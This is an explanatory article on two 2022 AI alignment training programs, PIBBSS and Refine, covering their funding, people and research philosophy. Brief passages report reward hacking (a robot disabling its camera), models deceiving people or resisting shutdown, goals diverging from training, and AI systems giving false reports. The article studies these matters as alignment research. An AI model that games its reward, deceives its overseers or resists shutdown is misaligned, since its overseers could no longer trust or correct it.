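# The PIBBSS Fellowship and the Refine Incubator of 2022

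## The two programs and the field in 2022

PIBBSS and Refine were two small training programs in AI alignment research that took their first participants in the summer of 2022. PIBBSS, a summer fellowship, paired researchers from fields such as biology, neuroscience, physics and philosophy with people already working on alignment. Refine, an incubator at the London company Conjecture, gave five people three months to come up with their own research directions. The organisers of both programs thought that alignment research drew on too narrow a range of ideas, and the same charitable fund financed both. Refine ended after that one cohort, while PIBBSS has continued to take fellows. The *PIBBSS* page on the discussion site LessWrong, which indexes posts, lists calls for applicants up to January 2026.

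### Alignment and some ways of working on it

Alignment is the problem of making AI systems, especially very capable ones, pursue what their designers or users intend. For a talk on the subject, the interpretability researcher Been Kim borrowed a colleague's definition, which splits the problem into a technical question (how to build values into a system) and a normative one (which values to build in) (Kim, 2023, *Alignment and Interpretability*). A common illustration is a thought experiment in which a superintelligent machine is told to make paper clips and does so at the expense of everything else people care about. The Santa Fe Institute retold it when presenting a December 2022 column by the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who pointed out that computers misinterpret what people want all the time, often with funny results. The people behind PIBBSS and Refine worried about systems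 so capable that such a misinterpretation would do serious damage.

Conceptual alignment research mainly uses argument, models and mathematics to work out what the alignment problem is and how anyone could solve it. In a well-known example, Evan Hubinger and four co-authors compared the training of a neural network to biological evolution. Evolution selected humans for passing on their genes, yet humans ended up wanting many other things, and many of them use contraception. Hubinger and his co-authors argued that training could likewise favour one goal but produce a system that pursues a different one. In 2022 most conceptual alignment research appeared on the Alignment Forum, a moderated website, rather than in journals.

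Prosaic alignment research assumes that developers will build advanced AI with roughly today's machine-learning methods, so it makes sense to study existing systems. A typical project, proposed in Conjecture's founding announcement (2022), was to train a language model to label the neurons of a neural network so that people could tell what the network's parts do.

The two terms are not opposites, though newcomers in 2022 sometimes thought they were. "Conceptual" describes how someone works, while "prosaic" describes what they assume about future AI. Paul Christiano, who coined the term "prosaic alignment", does mostly conceptual work. Conjecture's staff also combined the two when they proposed thinking of GPT-like language models as simulators, which can play out many different text-producing processes, instead of as agents with goals of their own. That is a claim about present-day models,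 and they reached it mainly by argument.

Agent foundations is theoretical work on what agency, goals and optimisation are, meant to support later alignment methods. One problem it studies is corrigibility, the property of an AI system that lets its operators correct it or switch it off. This is hard to capture in mathematics because a system pursuing almost any goal will achieve less of it once switched off. Researchers in agent foundations try to describe an agent that would still be corrigible. The independent researcher John Wentworth later gave a talk in PIBBSS's speaker series, *AI would be a lot less alarming if we understood agents*, on why basic questions about agency, of the sort that biologists and systems theorists already ask, matter for progress in alignment. Agent foundations is therefore a more natural place for a biologist or a philosopher to contribute than research on the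 internals of language models.

### A field of a few hundred people

Very few people did AI safety research for a living in 2022. *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers*, from September of that year, counted 277 full-time technical researchers and 86 non-technical ones, who worked on areas such as policy and governance, and rounded these figures to 300 and 100. It included only people whose work was meant to reduce existential risk from advanced AI, and counted them at each organisation using staff pages, publication lists, LinkedIn and questions to employees.

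These numbers are uncertain. The range for technical researchers ran from 99 to 558, and the author revised several non-technical entries after readers objected that they were too high. Other estimates from the same year mostly put the number of technical researchers between 100 and 200. Nobody's best guess was in the thousands, and the individual groups were small, with about 25 people at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, 20 each at DeepMind and OpenAI, and 10 at Conjecture. Around 80 people belonged to none of the listed organisations, including Wentworth, students on master's and PhD courses, and participants in programs such as Refine.

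The count does not separate conceptual researchers from the rest, but they were clearly a small part of it. Adam Shimi, who ran Refine, wrote in *What I Learned Running Refine* (2022) that he wanted the program to produce more people like "John, Paul, Vanessa, Evan, Steve, and the others". He could expect his readers to recognize Wentworth, Christiano, Vanessa Kosoy, Hubinger and Steve Byrnes by their first names.

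The usual way into the field was to work under an established researcher on that researcher's agenda. The clearest example is SERI MATS, a mentorship program that began in 2021–22 and was named partly after the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative. It matched each newcomer with a mentor for eight weeks. One participant in the pilot remembered it as more open-ended than the later rounds, so the apprenticeship format may have become more rigid over time. Apprenticeships also took place outside formal programs. A $45,000 grant paid a newcomer, Aysajan Eziz, to spend nine months as Wentworth's apprentice. The grantmaker admitted knowing little about Eziz and was betting mainly on the value of having more people work with Wentworth.

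AGI Safety Fundamentals offered a taught course that gave people the background but did not aim to produce new research. AI Safety Camp had people work on projects in teams, though its most recent edition had also moved towards the apprenticeship format. People could also work alone on a small grant, as Shimi had done before joining Conjecture. Shimi recalled that when he conceived Refine, most of these programs either did not exist or were not yet well established, and that people outside the United States had nothing they could join in person.

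The Long-Term Future Fund supported several of these routes. It is a grantmaker that grew out of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and it funds projects meant to improve the long-run future. *April 2023* (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), the fund's report on its grants since January 2022, lists $316,000 for SERI MATS in June 2022. The fund also paid for Eziz's apprenticeship and Shimi's independent research. Within about a year, it backed both the apprenticeship model and two programs that set out to do something different.

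### The PIBBSS fellowship

PIBBSS stands for Principles of Intelligent Behavior in Biological and Social Systems. Nora Ammann and a colleague who goes by TJ organised the fellowship, with Anna Gadjdova and Cara Selvarajah on the team. The call for applications, *Announcing the PIBBSS Summer Research Fellowship*, listed the Swiss Existential Risk Initiative, the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative (the SERI in SERI MATS) and the Center for Theoretical Study at Charles University in Prague as partner institutions. The organisers invited people from evolutionary biology, ecology, linguistics, sociology, legal theory, statistical mechanics and several other fields. They set a deadline of 16 January 2022 and later extended it by a week.

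The money came from the Long-Term Future Fund. The fund's report on the second half of 2021, *December 2021* by Bergal, Habryka and colleagues, records a grant of $305,000, about a seventh of everything the fund paid out in that period. Hubinger, then one of the fund's managers, evaluated the application and recommended the grant, mainly because of the quality of the mentors who had agreed to take part. His main worry was that people with strong backgrounds in other fields but little in AI safety might leave the field after the summer, and he supported the grant partly to find out whether they would.

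The fellowship ran for twelve weeks, from mid-June to early September 2022, with 20 fellows and 14 mentors. The organisers looked for people with graduate-level research experience, or the equivalent, in their own discipline. Alignment researchers proposed projects that needed outside expertise, and each fellow worked with a mentor on one project. One sample proposal was to find out what evolutionary biologists know about why organisms stay robust to mutation, and whether that knowledge could help in training AI systems that stay robust and correctable.

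Fellows could work from anywhere or use a shared office in Prague. The whole group met at two retreats, one outside Oxford at the start of the summer and one near Prague towards the end. Each fellow received $3,000 a month and help with travel and accommodation costs. A reading group on the risks of advanced AI ran for six weeks before the official start, since many fellows were new to the subject.

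### The Refine incubator

Refine was Adam Shimi's project. The Long-Term Future Fund had supported his work as an independent alignment researcher, most recently with a top-up of $17,355, before he joined Conjecture as one of its early staff. The idea for Refine came from his frustration at how slowly conceptual research was growing and from an earlier plan for an independent laboratory with Jessica Cooper.

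Conjecture was a new company, announced in April 2022 by Connor Leahy, Sid Black and Gabriel Alfour. It had offices in London, and its staff came largely from EleutherAI, a volunteer collective that had trained and released open language models. It was an unusual home for an incubator like Refine. Conjecture was for-profit, with venture capital from investors including Nat Friedman, Patrick and John Collison, Andrej Karpathy and Sam Bankman-Fried, and its founders wanted to sell products to pay for research at scale. They also held firmly prosaic assumptions, thinking that the first artificial general intelligence (AI with roughly the full range of human abilities) would probably come soon, and from modern machine-learning methods. Refine was meant to find research directions that nobody at the company had thought of, so Shimi's call for applicants promised that participants would not have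 to work on Conjecture's agenda or his own, and would owe the company nothing afterwards.

The founding announcement mentioned an incubator that Shimi would manage, and the call for applicants followed. By July, according to Conjecture's *How to Diversify Conceptual Alignment* (2022), in which Shimi explained the reasoning behind the program, the Long-Term Future Fund was paying for the first cohort, Conjecture was handling the logistics, and the program would run from August to October 2022. The five participants were Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, Chin Ze Shen, Tamsin Leake, Linda Linsefors and Paul Bricman. Two were already deeply involved in alignment, two had thought about it a great deal on their own, and one was fairly new to it.

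Shimi had planned to hold the whole program in London, but for administrative reasons it started in France and then moved to Conjecture's offices. He preferred this to starting partly online because he wanted the group together in person throughout. The call offered a stipend of about $3,000 a month after tax, plus travel and housing, which was similar to what PIBBSS fellows received.

| | PIBBSS fellowship | Refine |
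|---|---|---|
| Organisers | Nora Ammann, TJ and team | Adam Shimi, at Conjecture |
| Funder | Long-Term Future Fund | Long-Term Future Fund |
| Dates in 2022 | Mid-June to early September | August to October |
| Size | 20 fellows, 14 mentors | 5 participants, with Shimi as mentor |
| Stipend | $3,000 a month, plus support for travel and accommodation | About $3,000 a month after tax, plus travel and housing |
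| Place | Anywhere; optional office in Prague; retreats near Oxford and Prague | France, then London |
| Stated aim | Bring knowledge from fields that study intelligent behaviour in nature and society into alignment | Help new conceptual researchers create research directions of their own |

The two programs differed in size because they were designed differently. PIBBSS could take 20 people because 14 mentors shared the work of supervising them. Refine relied on what Shimi called a generalist mentor, someone who gives feedback on any approach instead of supervising work on their own agenda, and in 2022 Shimi was the only one.

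### The people the programs shared

Shimi also had a part in PIBBSS. The Alignment Forum's *PIBBSS* page credits him with the post that introduced the fellowship to alignment researchers in December 2021, about four months before Conjecture announced itself. He was not one of the organisers, and he said in the post that he was only helping with the writing and that the ideas came from Ammann and TJ. The organisers thanked him, among many others, when they looked back on the first summer.

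He also did not see the two programs as rivals. In the July piece for Conjecture, he described PIBBSS as a way of diversifying the field that did not directly aim to create new conceptual researchers, and he suggested that its fellows would be strong candidates for later Refine cohorts.

Hubinger, who had evaluated the PIBBSS grant for the fund, also agreed to look at the work of some Refine participants at the end of their three months. Wentworth and Byrnes agreed to do the same, and both appear in PIBBSS's list of thanks. This overlap is about what one would expect in a field of a few hundred people, where only a small number were known for conceptual work. But it meant that either program would have had trouble finding a qualified judge with no ties to the people running it.

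## PIBBSS's case for bringing in other disciplines

Scientists usually learn how something works by testing it, and engineers by building it and seeing what breaks. Neither method works well for AI systems that nobody has built yet, especially if the first failure could be a disaster. Nora Ammann called this the problem of epistemic access, and the case for PIBBSS starts from it. She explained her reasoning in a series of posts, *Thoughts in Philosophy of Science of AI Alignment*, and credited many of the ideas to her co-organiser TJ.

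### Intelligence that already exists

Ammann described a space of all possible forms of intelligent behaviour, in which today's AI systems occupy a small part and alignment means learning to move safely through the rest. Researchers in prosaic alignment explore the space by experimenting with current machine-learning systems and hoping that the lessons hold for later ones. Those in agent foundations often reason about a perfectly rational agent and assume that very capable systems will come close to it. A third approach, which PIBBSS tried to get more people to take, is to study the intelligent behaviour that already exists in brains, evolving populations, markets and institutions.

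Ammann called this approach an epistemic bet. Nobody can know in advance which assumption about future AI is right, so a research field does better to spread its work across several, as an investor diversifies. In *The space of systems and the space of maps*, Ammann and two colleagues later added that nobody knows where in the space of systems dangerous AI will appear. They thought it worth looking for theories general enough to cover everywhere it could.

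PIBBSS's approach can only work if intelligent systems follow some of the same principles whatever they are made of. In The Cognitive Revolution's podcast interview *What Biological & Social Systems Can Teach us About AI*, Ammann pointed to systems that do difficult work instead of starting from a definition of intelligence. An economy distributes resources, a task she said she would do badly herself, and a single cell grows into an organism with its parts in the right places. She was wary of starting from human concepts, because people evolved to notice events of a certain size and speed and could miss what an unfamiliar kind of AI is doing.

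Her main example of such research was the biologist Michael Levin's work on how groups of cells build and repair bodies. In *Cognition all the way down 2.0*, Chis-Ciure and Levin (2025) proposed identifying cognition by how efficiently a living system, from a single cell to a whole organism, searches for solutions to its problems. If a measure like that worked, researchers could compare a cell with a neural network directly. Without one, it is hard to rule out that people use "intelligence" for several unrelated things.

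Some researchers think the differences between living things and software go too deep for this. Jaeger, in *Naturalizing relevance realization*, argued that agency and cognition are fundamentally not computational. Kiefer (2025), in *On the possibility of deep alignment*, argued that software agents have no real motivation of their own. On this account, an animal's actions grow out of constant small fluctuations in its body, while a digital computer suppresses fluctuations in its transistors so that the program runs exactly as written. Kiefer took this to predict reward hacking, where a system scores well without doing what its designers wanted, as when a cleaning robot switches off its camera so that it registers no mess. But reward hacking is weak evidence for the theory, because people, who do have motivation of their own, also game badly chosen targets.

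Ammann answered such objections by saying that the principles only need to be mostly shared, and that researchers also learn something when an analogy fails. This is reasonable, but it makes the general claim very hard to refute, so it is more useful to test whether a particular analogy holds up.

### What other fields know, and when it transfers

Ammann's *List of fields/questions for interdisciplinary AI alignment research* named ten areas that might help, from evolutionary biology to political theory. Some entries are only pointers, but others contain an argument. For example, language works well enough to support whole civilisations, although nobody has proved that words match their meanings. Ammann suggested that reliability in practice might also be enough for alignment, but acknowledged that very powerful systems may require more certainty.

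One of PIBBSS's sample proposals, from Jan Kulveit, applied ecology to a question about AI. Alignment researchers disagree about whether advanced AI will take the form of general-purpose agents or many specialised services. Ecologists find many species in energy-rich places such as tropical rainforests, and many of them get their food in fairly simple ways. Where energy is scarce, there are fewer species, and several are more versatile. The proposal was to check whether that pattern holds across ecosystems, and whether the models behind it could help predict how cheap computing power affects the balance between specialised and general AI.

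Besides models, researchers can borrow single facts, methods and whole ways of working from other fields. Ammann mentioned facts such as the size of mammalian brains, which people use when forecasting AI progress. Neuroscientists have spent decades trying to work out what goes on in large networks of cells, and some PIBBSS fellows looked at which of their methods would suit artificial networks. Ammann also admired how bioengineers turn theory into simplified models, do most of their experiments on those, and only occasionally test the results on a living organism.

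Ammann borrowed two conditions from Herbert Simon's book *The Sciences of the Artificial* to separate good analogies from bad ones. The two systems must do the same job, and it must be possible to describe how they do it while ignoring what they are made of. Simon's example was electricity. Power from a nuclear station does not imitate power from a coal plant, because Maxwell's equations describe both. Ammann believes that intelligent behaviour is like electricity in this respect. But nobody has an equivalent of Maxwell's equations for intelligence, so each analogy needs its own argument.

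### A worked example: evolution and training

The comparison between evolution and neural network training, which Hubinger and his co-authors used, is probably the best-known analogy in alignment. Critics have also challenged it in more detail than any other.

Natural selection works on genes. Animals with some genes leave more surviving offspring than animals with others, so those genes become more common. The genes affect how a brain develops, and the brain then learns during the animal's life. In training, developers run a network on many examples and calculate a loss, a number that measures how far its output is from what they want. They then adjust the weights, the numbers inside the network that determine its behaviour, using a rule that in its simplest form is

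θ_new = θ_old − η∇L(θ_old)

where θ stands for the weights, L for the loss and η for the size of the step. The symbol ∇L gives the direction in which the loss rises fastest, so the rule moves the weights a little way in the opposite direction. Developers repeat this an enormous number of times, a procedure called gradient descent.

Evolution and neural network training both favour whatever gets good results, regardless of the motive behind it. A taste for sugar helped our ancestors eat well and have children, and it now makes people want ice cream. Hubinger and his co-authors relied on this part of the analogy, which carries over to neural networks because it doesn't depend on DNA. A network's good results in training therefore don't establish what it is trying to do.

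It is much harder to say how often training would go wrong in this way. In *The Standard Analogy*, an imagined dialogue, the pessimist defends the comparison by arguing that human evolution is the only example we have of an optimisation process producing general intelligence. But one example is a poor guide to frequency, and there are several reasons to think that training differs from evolution in important ways.

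Natural selection changes only the genome and has no direct control over what a person learns after birth, whereas gradient descent directly changes the weights that produce the behaviour. Some critics think this difference fully explains why humans stopped pursuing genetic fitness, because learning within a lifetime is vastly more powerful than natural selection and runs without its supervision. One reader asked whether AI models that reason at great length before answering might recreate those conditions. The reply was that developers can still train a model on its reasoning, but natural selection could never act on what an animal perceived. The strength of this objection may therefore depend on how developers train future models.

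Quintin Pope pointed out in *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* that humans evolved in an environment without ice cream, so selection could not act against a taste for it. Developers who see a model doing something they dislike can train it not to.

In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares used the evolution analogy to argue that current methods will produce AI with alien goals. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith replied in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* that training a language model differs from evolution in an important way. Evolution could not have made humans want genetic fitness as such, because until recently humans had no concept of it. Language models learn concepts like honesty and helpfulness from huge amounts of human writing before developers train them to behave in particular ways.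 Carlsmith accepted that a model can understand honesty without caring about it, but thought that having the concept made the motive more likely.

The position paper *Bounded Alignment* (2025) used a different biological comparison to reach a gloomier view. It argued that AI systems whose internal states are very unlike ours will usually lack a shared framework for agreeing on values with us, just as other animals do. The comparison seems less apt for language models than for other kinds of AI, since language models, unlike other animals, learned from human writing.

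It is not even clear that evolution failed with humans. *The Evolution Argument Sucks*, a 2026 post, points out that many traits other than the urge to reproduce have helped the human population grow. A stronger urge in the distant past might have left fewer people alive today. *Selective breeding as an alternate analogy for gradient* proposes comparing training to animal breeding instead. That seems closer, because a breeder, like a developer, has a purpose and can look at the results before continuing.

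Researchers can test how far the analogy holds by training a network on tasks where two goals call for the same behaviour, then changing the tasks so that the goals conflict and seeing which one it follows. They can also look at how deployed models behave. Carlsmith complained that people worried about alignment count every strange incident as evidence and ignore the many times a model behaves well in a new situation. When the models discussed in the essay deceived people or resisted shutdown, they mostly did so for reasons a person could recognise, such as finishing a task or being helpful. Carlsmith knew of no especially worrying case of a model going rogue for a truly alien goal, but warned that this could change fast. He still thought it plausible that the models' underlying motives were strange.

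Ammann advised distrusting any single analogy and putting more trust in points on which several agree. She noted that cancer cells work against the body they belong to, and that the interests of people within a company can differ from the company's. These cases suggest that conflict between a system and its parts is a common problem, but people chose them as examples of that problem, so they are not independent checks.

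All of this uses evolutionary biology that most educated people already know, but PIBBSS's proposal about robustness to mutation needed a specialist. Biologists have two explanations for why organisms tend to keep working when their genes change. One is that robust designs are so numerous that a random search will probably find them. The other is that selection favours robustness. If something like the first explanation holds for neural networks, developers might get robust behaviour with almost no extra effort, but if the second does, they would have to train for it.

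### Why the knowledge goes unused

Ammann called carrying an idea from one field to another epistemic translation. Someone has to know both fields in detail, spot the concepts they might share, and check where the analogy holds and where it breaks. Alignment researchers were supposed to do this themselves, but most did not have the time. According to the fellowship's announcement, Steve Byrnes was the exception who had really learned another field, neuroscience, for the purpose. Biologists and economists mostly had not heard of alignment and had no reason to work on it.

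Ammann thought academic careers make this worse because it is safer to work on topics that one's own discipline already values. An idea from one field may also be in a form that nobody in another can use. Her example was political philosophy, where someone would have to turn an idea like justice into mathematics before computer scientists could work with it. She thought academics did far too little of this work.

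Pairing each fellow with a mentor meant that neither needed to be an expert in both fields. The organisers expected some analogies to be shallow, and cited Yudkowsky's criticism of forecasts that use biology to predict when advanced AI will arrive. They hoped that the fellow would notice when an analogy misrepresented the source field and that the mentor would notice when it was irrelevant to AI. They also let the mentors propose the projects, reasoning that a researcher willing to spend time on an idea over a summer probably thinks it is promising.

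This protects against interdisciplinary work for its own sake, which the organisers said they were sceptical of. They wanted a specific research bet or a particular reason to find a question interesting. But mentors will tend to choose analogies they already find appealing. A biologist with an idea that no alignment researcher had thought of would have more trouble getting it onto the list, which is closer to the problem Shimi designed Refine to solve.

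The argument for bringing in outsiders has since won support in government. In October 2025 Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, gave a talk that Edmund Lau and colleagues wrote up as *Bringing more expertise to bear on alignment*. Irving estimated that alignment had received only a few thousand person-years of work, mostly on a handful of approaches, so the chance of finding a new and much better one might be higher than in a mature field. He wanted alignment researchers to restate their problems in the language of other disciplines and to say what each version leaves out. PIBBSS's mentors had been doing something similar on a small scale since 2022. The institute's Alignment Project now funds work across many fields, though Irving said there was a real chance that none of it would succeed.

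### The research map

Ammann and TJ asked the mentors which interdisciplinary questions interested them most and sorted the answers into six clusters. The example questions here come from Ammann's writing and interview and from the sample proposals.

| Cluster | A question that fits it |
|---|---|
| Understanding and interpreting minds and cognition | Which methods from neuroscience would help people see what a neural network is doing? |
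| Safe interfaces to human preferences | Do people learn from praise and criticism in ways that reward-based models of learning fail to capture? |
| Processes of knowledge production and reflection | Does science as a whole behave as if it were pursuing a goal? |
| Social and economic coordination | When does a market or an institution explain an event better than the choices of individuals do? |
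| Evolutionary selection for X | Why does evolution so often produce organisms built from separate modules? |
| Information and goals in autonomous behaviour | Could scientists learn to measure agency, as they once learned to measure temperature? |

The map is broad, and some of these questions are far from any method for making an AI system safe.

### What conceptual work can produce

In a post she finished during a blog-writing day for Refine, Ammann responded to researchers who worried about that distance. She described four kinds of result that conceptual alignment research can yield, using the same picture of a space to explore.

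Clearer concepts matter because researchers who are confused about what agency or a preference is will have trouble saying anything precise about a system that has them. Risk scenarios describe the mechanisms by which advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, as in the work of Hubinger and his co-authors. Target behaviour means the kinds of behaviour that would count as safe. Corrigibility is one candidate. Truthfulness is another, and has the advantage that nobody needs a full theory of human values to describe it. A formal proposal is a worked-out plan for building advanced AI safely, such as Paul Christiano's iterated amplification, in which people use AI assistants to help them train more capable systems.

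Ammann had many more examples of clearer concepts and of risk scenarios than of the other two, and she did not expect researchers to produce the four in order. A better understanding of agency might reveal a new risk scenario, and a failed proposal might show that the concept of agency behind it was flawed. An outside expert who clarified one concept could therefore help even without a plan for solving alignment.

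### The long road from theory to safer systems

It is fair to ask whether that help would ever reach a real AI system. In January 2022, Rice and Manheim examined this question in *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs as a Useful Path*, focusing on agent foundations as practised at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky and Soares work. They found that supporters and critics were often arguing about different claims.

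The most modest claim is that the research is useful for some safety questions, though not more important than other work. A stronger claim is that nobody can align advanced AI while people are so confused about what agents are. Supporters compare this to trying to reach the Moon without having invented calculus. Others hope for a precise theory, which might show that somebody could build at least one AI system that people can understand and predict well enough to trust. A far harder goal is a theory that does this for every system, including those developers have built by methods they do not understand.

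Rice and Manheim called a theory precise if people could build two or more further steps of reasoning on it before its simplifications caused trouble, and imprecise otherwise. They said economics would be precise, for example, if economists could reason all the way from individual preferences through trade and markets to inflation. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, doubted that theories of rational agents would ever be that precise, and thought imprecise ones were too weak to help with alignment.

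PIBBSS's projects are open to the same criticism. The robustness proposal, for instance, goes from facts about organisms to a theory of evolutionary search, then to a claim about neural networks, and finally to a way of training them. An error at any step could ruin the result. PIBBSS has one advantage over the mathematical study of ideal agents, because biologists can check their theories against real organisms. Researchers can also test claims about neural networks on existing ones, much as bioengineers go back and forth between theory and experiment. In 2022, though, the organisers found that fellows struggled most with the step towards present-day machine learning.

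Rice and Manheim did find wide agreement that a range of approaches is worth having, which is also Ammann's argument for making the bet. They also recorded an objection from Wei Dai, a writer on decision theory, who stopped working on the subject partly out of concern that progress on it could make AI more capable faster than it made AI safe. That concern seems at least as serious for research on natural intelligence, since artificial neural networks were originally inspired by brains. The organisers' list of ways the fellowship could fail, published with the announcement, did not include it.

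## Refine's case for new independent researchers

Mentors proposed the projects at PIBBSS, whereas Adam Shimi wanted newcomers to come up with their own. He explained why in the July 2022 piece for Conjecture, and in *What I Learned Running Refine* he described the goal as more researchers with "their own radically different agendas".

### Why alignment might need more approaches

Shimi would not have bet on any alignment proposal that existed in 2022. In *Productive Mistakes, Not Perfect Answers*, a post from that spring, he raised a doubt about the work of each well-known conceptual researcher he discussed. Steve Byrnes was studying how to align AI that works like a brain, and Shimi was not convinced that developers would build that kind first. Vanessa Kosoy was developing a mathematical theory that Shimi thought promising for several technical problems, but he worried that it left out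 how to infer what people value.

Few people in the field dispute this starting point. *Affine: A Retrospective*, by the organisers of a later program, complains that researchers reliably improve the formal tools they already have but acquire new ones too slowly, and that few of those tools are meant to cover the whole problem.

Shimi then argued from the history of science that important discoveries, especially where evidence is hard to get, rarely come from one person who sees the whole answer. Many people each find part of it, and someone may put the parts together at the end. He referred readers to *Is Water H2O?*, by the philosopher of science Hasok Chang, especially the chapters on electrolysis and chemical atomism.

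Early nineteenth-century chemists knew that about eight grams of oxygen combine with one gram of hydrogen to make water. An oxygen atom must therefore weigh eight times as much as a hydrogen atom if a water molecule contains one atom of each, or sixteen times as much if it contains two hydrogen atoms and one oxygen atom. Chemists could not work out the formula without the atomic weights, or the weights without the formula. John Dalton assumed one atom of each. Other chemists measured the volumes of reacting gases, or how much heat it took to warm solid elements, and each method gave part of the answer and some misleading results. Chemists took about half a century to agree on H2O.

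Shimi concluded from this that alignment needed more people with different approaches. He did not think that finding cleverer people would be a substitute. Alignment researchers liked to ask which colleague they would most want ten copies of, and he objected that one person's way of looking at a problem soon stops yielding new evidence. His example was Einstein, who was less of a mathematician than Henri Poincaré but better at noticing what known physics already implied.

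Shimi admitted that science would be too slow at its historical pace, since he thought very advanced AI might be only 5 to 15 years away. He proposed studying what had delayed past discoveries and removing those obstacles. He hoped science could be sped up this way, but the half-century debate about water offers little support for that.

### Productive mistakes

Shimi used the term "productive mistake" for an approach that fails as a full solution but teaches something to build on. He took the idea from the mathematician Goro Shimura, who envied his friend Yutaka Taniyama's gift for making mistakes that mostly went in the right direction.

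Shimi's examples included Eliciting Latent Knowledge, a research problem published in 2021 by Paul Christiano's organisation, the Alignment Research Center. The problem is how to get an AI system to report what it actually knows, even when a false answer would look just as good to its developers. Shimi disagreed with the framing and with every solution proposed until then, but he thought the problem had been worth posing because it pushed people either to solve it or to explain exactly why they could not.

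This way of judging research needs some limit, or any failure could count as productive. Shimi's limit was that the researchers he praised all understood the basic reasons for thinking alignment is hard. Refine therefore had to teach those reasons before asking anyone for ideas.

### Epistemological vigilance

Some of those reasons concern the ordinary methods of science. The philosopher Gaston Bachelard used the term "epistemological vigilance" for the habit of spelling out and questioning the assumptions behind one's methods, and Pierre Bourdieu and two other French sociologists took it up. In *Epistemological Vigilance for Alignment* (2022), Shimi listed six assumptions that usually make research workable but that he thought might fail in alignment.

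| Assumption | Where it usually holds | Why it may fail in alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Boundedness: designers can estimate the most a system will have to withstand | Building a bridge | Nobody knows a useful limit on how capable an AI system could become |
| Direct access: researchers can experiment on the thing itself | Studying fluids or brains | The systems that worried Shimi did not yet exist |
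| Iteration: people can fail safely and try again | Designing drugs | One failure could be a catastrophe |
| Relaxed ergodicity: what a system might do now is a good guide to what it will do later | Gas in a box | A system that pursues a goal strongly makes unlikely outcomes likely |
| Closedness: researchers can study the thing in isolation | Physics experiments | A capable system may exploit details that the researchers left out |
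| Newtonian behaviour: an intervention has a predictable effect | Structural engineering | A system that pursues a goal may find another route when someone blocks the first |

The Apollo program shows why iteration matters so much. Shimi was struck by how often things broke. Engines vibrated violently or blew up, and metal sheets warped in simulated space temperatures. Engineers tested each part under as many conditions as they could and kept fixing it until it held. They could fail on the ground and try again, which alignment researchers may not be able to do.

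Shimi asked readers only to check the six assumptions, not to accept that all of them fail. Conjecture's position, given in an appendix, was that each fails by default. Either way, vigilance supports his argument for variety. If none of the usual methods works reliably, researchers have reason to collect evidence in several imperfect ways and compare the results, as the chemists did.

### Why few people were trying

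Shimi thought researchers with new approaches were scarce partly because newcomers absorbed their mentors' ontological commitments, or assumptions about what the problem consists of. Someone who learns alignment from a researcher studying how training produces unintended goals will probably see it as a problem about training, while someone taught by an agent foundations researcher will probably see it as a problem about what agents are. Both may then struggle to take seriously an approach that fits neither view.

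The call for applicants made a similar point with a story about a professional juggler who looked for new moves everywhere except in other jugglers' acts. He found them in a ballet, a flock of geese and a paper punch. Other jugglers copied the moves, but the copies looked wrong.

Shimi also thought that false ideas about the entry requirements put people off. Many believed they had to read all the earlier work on alignment, but he said the field was broad but not deep, so a few key ideas mattered more. Others believed they had to master mathematics and philosophy, but he thought much good conceptual work used only the basics of either. He also disagreed that everyone needed a background in machine learning, because people could learn the relevant parts as they went, and some approaches did not depend on today's methods.

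Newcomers working alone also got almost no feedback. Even established researchers received few useful comments on the Alignment Forum, and most feedback came from asking colleagues privately, which is hard for someone without contacts. Shimi argued that without feedback, people lose motivation and cannot tell whether their work still bears on the main problem.

Even when researchers received comments, these could be unhelpful. In *Mosaic and Palimpsests*, Shimi (2022) distinguished research that fits into a clear structure from the start, like tiles in a mosaic, from research that keeps rewriting its earlier versions, like a reused manuscript. He thought readers preferred the first kind and often criticised the second for lacking a finished structure. Christiano's posts, which return to the same few topics and correct what he wrote before, are of the second kind. New approaches usually start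 out that way too, so this preference would hurt newcomers most.

Refine's generalist mentor was Shimi's answer to both the lack of feedback and the influence of existing agendas.

### How Shimi saw the other programs

Shimi said he was excited about the other training programs but thought none of them filled this gap. He called the SERI MATS model an "accelerated PhD" and put the latest AI Safety Camp, which he had helped with, in the same category. Earlier camps had lacked detailed feedback. He thought AGI Safety Fundamentals taught the subject largely through the assumptions of Richard Ngo, who designed the course. PIBBSS aimed for variety, but in his view not necessarily for new approaches.

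### Objections

Shimi's historical argument covers only ideas that worked out. One reader of *Productive Mistakes, Not Perfect Answers* agreed that many great ideas had looked like garbage at first, but suspected that plenty of bad ideas had too. The reader asked whether the good ones shared any feature that people could have recognised at the time. Without an answer, a program like Refine can learn from this history to expect many failures but not much about what to support.

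The same reader pointed out that a failed idea in the history of science counts as a success if it proves useful for anything. Alignment researchers need ideas that help with one particular problem, perhaps before a deadline. That seems too much to ask of a single summer's work, but this difference does mean that the success rate in chemistry overstates what alignment researchers should expect.

Another reader complained that Shimi had assumed the problem was solvable. Kurt Gödel is best known for proving that mathematicians could not have the complete and consistent system they were looking for, and the reader wanted at least a few people to try something similar for alignment. Shimi was open to this. The idea fits his argument well, since a field that trains newcomers to extend existing proposals is unlikely to produce many people who try to prove that no proposal can work.

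Another doubt was whether newcomers could bring in ideas from other fields. One commenter on the call for applicants wrote that skills hardly transfer between fields except in people who have mastered the first one. The commenter was recalling popular books on learning, so this is weak evidence. If it is right, though, PIBBSS had the better plan, because it recruited experienced researchers. The case of Byrnes, whom Shimi credited with a robust way of carrying results over from neuroscience, supports the same conclusion.

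Roman Leventov, who had worked as a software engineer, agreed with Shimi that no existing approach is enough by itself but drew the opposite conclusion. In *For alignment we should simultaneously use multiple theories*, he argued that human values are too complicated for any simple mathematical theory, so every theory will miss something and developers should use several together. In his made-up example, one theory captures 90% of what matters, a second raises the total to 95%, and a third raises it to 97%.

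Leventov therefore wanted the field to concentrate on at most five to seven existing theories. He thought these should be scientifically sound, practical to build into software, and already backed by a laboratory or an influential researcher. In *A multi-disciplinary view on AI safety research*, he added that more independent researchers should join teams with a shared agenda instead of each developing a separate theory of intelligence.

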